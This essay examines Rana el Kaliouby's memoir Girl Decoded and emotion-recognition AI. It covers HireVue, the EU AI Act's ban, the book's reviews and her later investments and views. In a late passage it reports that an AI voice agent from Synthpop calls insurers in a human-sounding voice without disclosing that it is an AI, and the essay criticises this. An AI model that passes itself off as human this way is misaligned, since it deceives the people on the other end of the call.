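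The company's explanation damages el Kaliouby's case more than the complaint does. HireVue said its language analysis had improved so much that analyzing video no longer added significant value. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, explained that people's words and faces mostly convey the same information. She did find that facial movements correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter, but most of the time the company didn't need them. El Kaliouby likes to say that only about 10% of communication is in the words. If that were true of job interviews, dropping facial analysis should have made HireVue's assessments much worse.

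The company did this research itself, and it had other reasons to stop analyzing faces. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, admitted that the visual analysis wasn't worth the public concern it caused. But the company had built a product on facial analysis, so it had a strong incentive to find that the analysis worked.

HireVue also published an outside audit by the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA (2021) explains the four-fifths rule, the usual American test for discrimination in hiring. An employer compares each group's pass rate with that of the most successful group, and a ratio below 0.8 indicates a problem. For example, if 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7, and the tool fails the test.

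The auditors concluded that HireVue's assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. But they examined only one representative use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and they did not test how well emotion software works on faces of different races. Passing the four-fifths rule would not have shown that the assessments judged candidates well, because a lottery would also pass it easily.

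The rule is also hard to apply to disability, because employers often don't collect data on it. This gap is a particular problem for face-reading software. Merve Hickok, an AI ethics specialist interviewed by SHRM, points out that disabilities can change facial expressions. The software might therefore put autistic applicants at a disadvantage, even though el Kaliouby first developed the technology to help autistic people.

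She is right that human interviewers are biased, and software has the advantage of treating a thousand applicants consistently and letting auditors test it repeatedly for unequal results. But a program that hundreds of employers use will repeat the same mistake at all of them, while a bad interviewer affects only one. Employers also don't have to choose between a human interviewer and a program that reads faces. They can ask every applicant the same questions and judge the answers, which is roughly what HireVue fell back on, although it kept pauses and tone of voice as small factors.

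The HireVue case also shows the limits of treating technology as neutral and watching out for bad actors. HireVue wasn't spying on anyone and wanted to reduce bias, so a careful developer could have licensed software to it in good conscience.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Union has gone further than asking for consent. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their annual global turnover, according to Pingen (2025).

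The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the ban took effect, to explain how it interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission justifies the ban by pointing to the doubtful science, the risk of discrimination, and the weak position of workers and students, which are also problems for el Kaliouby's rules. It refers to Feldman Barrett's review for the scientific doubts, and cites a 2007 paper on autism by el Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen for the benefits of emotion recognition in medicine and safety.

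The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. A program may record that someone is smiling, but inferring that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. Mind Reader's lower layers, which detect nods and smiles, would fall outside that definition, while its top layer, which infers what the person is thinking or feeling, would probably fall inside.

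Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal but "high-risk", a category that brings extra duties, such as technical documentation and quality management. El Kaliouby's promised uses, together with Affectiva's ad tests, therefore come out very differently:

| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Glasses that help autistic people read faces | Allowed, even at work or school, under the medical exception |
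| Cars that detect tired drivers | Outside the emotion rules, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Cars that detect angry drivers | High-risk; if the driver is at work, allowed only where safety strictly requires it |
| Devices that detect illness early | Allowed in medical care, but employers and schools may not screen for depression or burnout |
| Assistants that track mood | High-risk if they use the voice or face; outside the emotion rules if they use only text |
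| Software that helps recruiters choose people | Banned if it infers emotions, because the workplace includes hiring |
| Teaching software that measures engagement | Banned if a school or university uses it; high-risk in an app that someone chooses privately |
| Tests of viewers' reactions to ads | High-risk |

The Commission doesn't discuss angry drivers, so that row is based on its general rules. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly and says therapeutic uses should involve certified medical devices.

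The Act's ban has no exception for employees who consent, which is its sharpest break with el Kaliouby's approach. The Commission does allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training. It protects the employee by requiring that the results never reach the human-resources department or affect the person's job, rather than by relying on consent.

The law restricts the idea that fits el Kaliouby's argument best, building emotion AI into the platforms people use to communicate. The guidelines give the example of software that monitors the emotional tone of a work team's video calls to improve social awareness and prevent conflict, which the Commission considers prohibited. Friends and families could still use such a tool, but el Kaliouby couldn't use it in Europe to check her own team's mood.

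The Act is more permissive about surveillance than el Kaliouby was. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't stop a supermarket or bank from using cameras to spot suspicious customers, as long as the business protects its employees from tracking. It also doesn't normally cover a system that looks for angry faces in a crowd. Affectiva turned down this sort of work, as Smithsonian Magazine also noted in a profile of her. Other European laws, including data protection law, may still forbid particular systems.

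The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the systems affected. Article 50(3) separately requires that people be told when such a system is analysing them. This duty appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment gave extra time only for a neighbouring rule on AI-generated content. It is less than el Kaliouby asked for, although data protection law can also require consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially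 modified after that date, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

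## How reviewers received the book, and what its author did next

Publishers Weekly ran the first review, unsigned, on 24 January 2020, three months before publication. The reviewer called *Girl Decoded* an appealing manifesto for emotion AI but "only a serviceable memoir", and thought el Kaliouby was sincere about her work but wrote superficially about her life, as if she were trying too hard to be a role model.

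Reviews in two of the best-known publications to cover the book were much warmer. Vijaysree Venkatraman, a science journalist in Boston, called it "riveting" in Science on 5 June 2020. Her review, which appeared under the heading "Science Lives", is mostly about el Kaliouby's life. She retells the story of el Kaliouby's visit to her father's office in Abu Dhabi, where a colleague called him "Abu Rana", or father of Rana. Arab men are conventionally called the father of their eldest son, and those without sons usually go by their own first names. El Kaliouby realised that her father must have been talking about her at work, and with pride. If the book has many such stories, the Publishers Weekly review was a little harsh.

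Adrian Woolfson was more interested in the machines. In The Wall Street Journal's *‘Girl Decoded’ Review*, from about 3 June 2020, he imagines cars that slow down when the driver is anxious and software that discovers emotions between the familiar ones. In a passage on Random House's page for the book, he writes that el Kaliouby "opens up new hope" of dealing with the empathy crisis, which he takes to be real and universal. He also suggests that Othello might have understood Desdemona better with an emotion-reading device. The example is a poor one, because Desdemona is innocent and frightened, and Othello mistakes her distress for guilt. Ekman, the psychologist behind the theory of basic emotions, named this mistake the "Othello error". A device that detected her distress perfectly without identifying its cause would have made things worse.

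Library Journal recommended the book to a range of readers, especially those who want to know more about women in technology. Its reviewer enjoyed the irony that el Kaliouby misread other people's emotions while trying to teach computers to read them.

Kirkus Reviews was the most sceptical. Its unsigned review calls the book "fairly one-sided" and says el Kaliouby treats emotionally intelligent machines as inevitable, so she explains how they would work more than she argues for them. The reviewer wanted deeper thought about technology addiction, conflicts between corporate interests and public trust, and what happens when people expect machines to respond to them. El Kaliouby turned down surveillance money, but that does not fully answer the second complaint. Even a respectable customer, such as an advertiser who pays to learn which images move people, can have interests that differ from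 those of the people on camera. The complaint about addiction has held up best, because el Kaliouby now worries about something very similar.

Only the ACCU reviewer, the former fellow student, asked how often the software is wrong. The reviewer admits to possible bias and recommends the book, but notes that it deals with accuracy "only briefly". In this field 90% accuracy counts as good, which still means one mistake in ten, and people tend to believe a result because a computer produced it. The reviewer adds that humans can be worse, and recalls that they were wrong as much as 30% of the time in one of el Kaliouby's experiments. If this is the experiment in her thesis where people scored 71% at best, 30% was roughly their lowest error rate, and humans did even worse than the reviewer suggests.

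None of these reviewers tested the underlying scientific claim that a face shows what a person feels. Venkatraman describes facial expressions as a proxy for a person's mental state. Even the ACCU reviewer's error rates make sense only if the face contains a right answer for the software to find. Feldman Barrett and her colleagues had challenged that assumption in 2019, and it was still being questioned on 30 November 2026, when India New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026) covered a Northeastern researcher's view that faces give only partial evidence of emotion.

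### Readers, prizes and endorsements

Readers on Goodreads liked the book more than the trade press did. By March 2026 it had 1,327 ratings, averaging about 4.1 out of 5. Some of the most glowing reviews came in the first two weeks after publication from accounts with only one review, including that of someone who knew el Kaliouby at Cambridge.

One critical reader, an Egyptian woman who hopes to work in AI, admires el Kaliouby but found the book annoying. She argues that el Kaliouby came from the upper classes, had a supportive family and husband, never had to worry about money, and was always choosing "between a good situation and a better one". Her claim that the book never mentions money is overstated. In the first chapter, el Kaliouby calls her family "well-off, certainly, but not wealthy" and describes the comforts her parents gave up to pay for private schools. But the reader is right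 that this background made the risks easier to take, and it limits how far other Egyptian girls can follow el Kaliouby's example.

Another reader, who got a free copy when Affectiva promoted the book to student computer-science groups around 2021, gave it one and a half stars. This reader thought the second half, on the uses of emotion AI, read like a pitch, and wanted el Kaliouby to go deeper into religion, feminism and surveillance. A third reader liked the book but wanted more about social media, a fair request given that el Kaliouby's case starts from cruelty online.

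Random House reports that the book made the longlist for the Porchlight Business Book Award and that Parade named it one of the best books of the year. El Kaliouby's speakers' agency, Stern Strategy Group, calls the book a bestseller in its profile *Rana el Kaliouby* but doesn't name a list.

Random House also prints endorsements, which, unlike reviews, publishers collect to sell books. They come from Arianna Huffington, the psychologists Adam Grant and Daniel Gilbert, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others. In one, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, wrongly credits el Kaliouby with inventing "machines with emotions", which she has never claimed to want. Another endorser, Peter Diamandis, runs the venture fund BOLD Capital Partners. El Kaliouby was a venture partner there by 2026, according to Deque, a company whose accessibility conference she addressed that year.

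### The sale to Smart Eye

In May 2021, thirteen months after the book came out, Affectiva agreed to be bought by Smart Eye, a listed Swedish competitor, for $73.5 million, mostly in shares. The sale closed in June. Affectiva had raised about $50 million from investors, so it sold for roughly one and a half times what they had put in. Stern calls this a successful exit, but it was modest by the standards of venture capital, where a few large wins have to pay for many failures.

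The technology survived in the two markets where it already had paying customers. Stern's profile, last modified in July 2025, reports that carmakers use it to improve road safety and that a quarter of the Fortune Global 500 use it to test reactions to ads, videos and television. The agency mentions health care and education in much less detail. It advertises el Kaliouby's talk on marketing by describing a Hershey's promotion in which a machine gave people candy bars for smiling. The science is not a problem in this case, because the machine only has to detect a smile, whether or not the person is happy.

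El Kaliouby became Smart Eye's deputy chief executive and later stepped back to an advisory role. In 2022 she co-founded AI Operators Fund, which has invested in 40 companies. She then founded Blue Tulip Ventures with Gabi Zijderveld, Affectiva's former marketing chief. The firm backs young companies building what she calls "human-centric AI", meaning AI that is ethical and good for people and the planet. Since September 2024 she has hosted the Masters of Scale podcast *Pioneers of AI*. She is also an executive fellow at Harvard Business School.

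El Kaliouby has not ruled out starting another company. In an April 2026 interview for Masters of Scale's *ChatGPT doesn’t want you to email your ex*, she told her interviewer, MIT professor Sinan Aral, that she would have to fall in love with an idea as much as she did with Affectiva.

### What she has kept from the book

El Kaliouby's slogan about humanizing technology before it dehumanizes us is still in use. Masters of Scale changed "technology" to "AI" for the title of *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*, a recording of her keynote with the journalist Bob Safian at the South by Southwest festival on 15 March 2026. She told him that the industry had made great progress on machines' IQ but was badly behind on their EQ, which she called the next frontier. She argued that developers build what they can measure and that every current benchmark measures IQ, so the field needs benchmarks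 for EQ. Some already exist, such as the ones Schlegel and her colleagues gave to language models, but those are written tests that leave out faces and voices.

She also told Safian that only 7% of human communication is in the choice of words and that the other 93% is nonverbal. These figures go back to two small experiments from 1967 by the psychologist Albert Mehrabian and his colleagues, one of which used only the spoken word "maybe". People judged how much a speaker liked someone, and Mehrabian combined the results into a formula:

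liking = 0.07 × words + 0.38 × voice + 0.55 × face

The formula describes how people judge someone's feelings or attitudes, particularly when the words and the tone conflict, and Mehrabian has warned against applying it to communication in general. If it applied that broadly, a transcript of el Kaliouby's keynote would be almost useless, but it is easy to follow. When Aral referred a few weeks later to "clichéd statistics" on the subject, el Kaliouby retreated to saying that most communication is nonverbal.

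She made the more careful point to Aral that most AI products have no camera running during a conversation, so they can tell that a user is stressed or sad only if the user says so. But she also described writing a letter to an ex-boyfriend and asking ChatGPT whether to send it. She expected flattery, but it advised firmly against sending the letter and explained why at length, and she took the advice. Without seeing her face, the program had given her the sort of advice she might want from a perceptive friend. This is one anecdote, and nobody knows how the ex-boyfriend would have reacted.

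Her political views on technology have changed little. She still relies on consumers' buying power, and told Safian that choosing which AI company gets their $20 a month is a way for people to "vote with our feet". She still wants more diverse teams, but now also gives an economic reason: if men start and fund nearly all the AI companies, women will miss out on the wealth. Three of the four companies Blue Tulip had invested in by then had female chief executives. She also told Aral that Affectiva had turned down political polling because someone could easily use the software to manipulate voters.

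### What has changed

El Kaliouby does not mention the "empathy crisis" in her recent interviews. She now talks about loneliness, and she sees a new danger in AI: "My biggest concern is what it does to human relationships", she told Kirsner (2025) in *Is AI a Bubble… or a Massive Opportunity?* She thinks there is a very fine line between an assistant that makes people productive and a companion that takes them away from other people. At MIT, too, she said the damage to relationships and mental health scares her most, although she was more hopeful than worried overall.

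This is a bigger change than she acknowledges. In 2020 she argued that machines were driving people apart because they were emotion-blind, and that the solution was to give them EQ. The companions that worry her now attract people partly because they are patient and seem to understand. She admires the film *Her* because Samantha, an operating system, uses emotional intelligence to lift a lonely man out of depression. But the same skill also leads him to fall for Samantha, and el Kaliouby finds real relationships with bots scary. More EQ may make a chatbot better at noticing that someone is in trouble, but it will also make the chatbot harder to leave.

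Her answer is to limit what such systems are used for. She told Safian that AI can act as a therapist or a supportive companion at two in the morning, but must not replace a human one. She also said that a human should oversee it and that developers should test every new model against safety benchmarks before release. She mentioned young people who had harmed themselves after using chatbots. As in 2020, she prefers companies that are "almost self-regulating", as she put it to Aral. But a compulsory test before release could be a much firmer check than best practices, depending on who sets the pass mark. She also discusses guardrails and regulation on her podcast, in Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, with Max Tegmark and Kevin Esvelt, two MIT professors concerned with AI safety.

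Her investments don't always fit these views comfortably. Blue Tulip backs Tough Day, which makes an AI manager called Tuffy that employees can use for problems they would rather not take to human resources. She told Kirsner, apparently as a sign that it works, that people use it for about 45 minutes on average. Later in the same conversation she said companies should not simply maximise the time people spend with bots, and that Tuffy should perhaps send someone who spends four hours a day with it back to their real boss.

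Synthpop, which she invested in before starting Blue Tulip, is a harder case. It makes a voice agent that phones health insurers on behalf of patients. The agent's voice is modelled on the chief executive's, and it says "like" and "umm". Kirsner asked whether it tells the insurer that it is an AI. "It does not", she replied, and added that the agent had made so many calls from its number that the head of an insurer rang up about it. This doesn't strictly break her 2020 rule, which covered emotional data. But she based that rule on people knowing what a machine is doing with them, and the clerk who answers the phone doesn't know that the caller is a machine.

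El Kaliouby has described a successor to her old emotion prosthetic that suits her argument better. She told Aral that she wants an AI to do what an assistant does in *The Devil Wears Prada* when she whispers the name of an approaching party guest to her boss. The AI would use a camera, el Kaliouby's contacts and the context of the conversation to help her be "more connected, more empathetic". This is very similar to the voice in the autistic children's earpiece. So far, though, the two companies she backs in this area, Goodword and Via AI, help people manage their contacts and get introductions to sales prospects. Consent is also a problem. Aral recalled that users of his own similar start-up were reluctant to connect their email, and el Kaliouby agreed that trust was a big issue. Even a willing user can't consent for the many people whose messages are in her inbox.

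### Her AI double

El Kaliouby now has a digital twin, an AI version of herself based on the memoir, her podcasts and her interviews. Venkatraman, who reviewed the book for Science, reports in an undated update on her website that the twin is authorized to speak for el Kaliouby and can do so in Mandarin and Spanish. Carol Colman co-wrote the memoir, so the twin may partly imitate Colman's style.

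El Kaliouby was less sure of the twin in Austin. She would happily send it to China to give a talk in Mandarin, which she doesn't speak, but she asked how she could trust it out in the world if it might answer a question differently from her. "We're not there yet", she told Safian. She also doesn't much like the twin, because it lacks her smile and energy.
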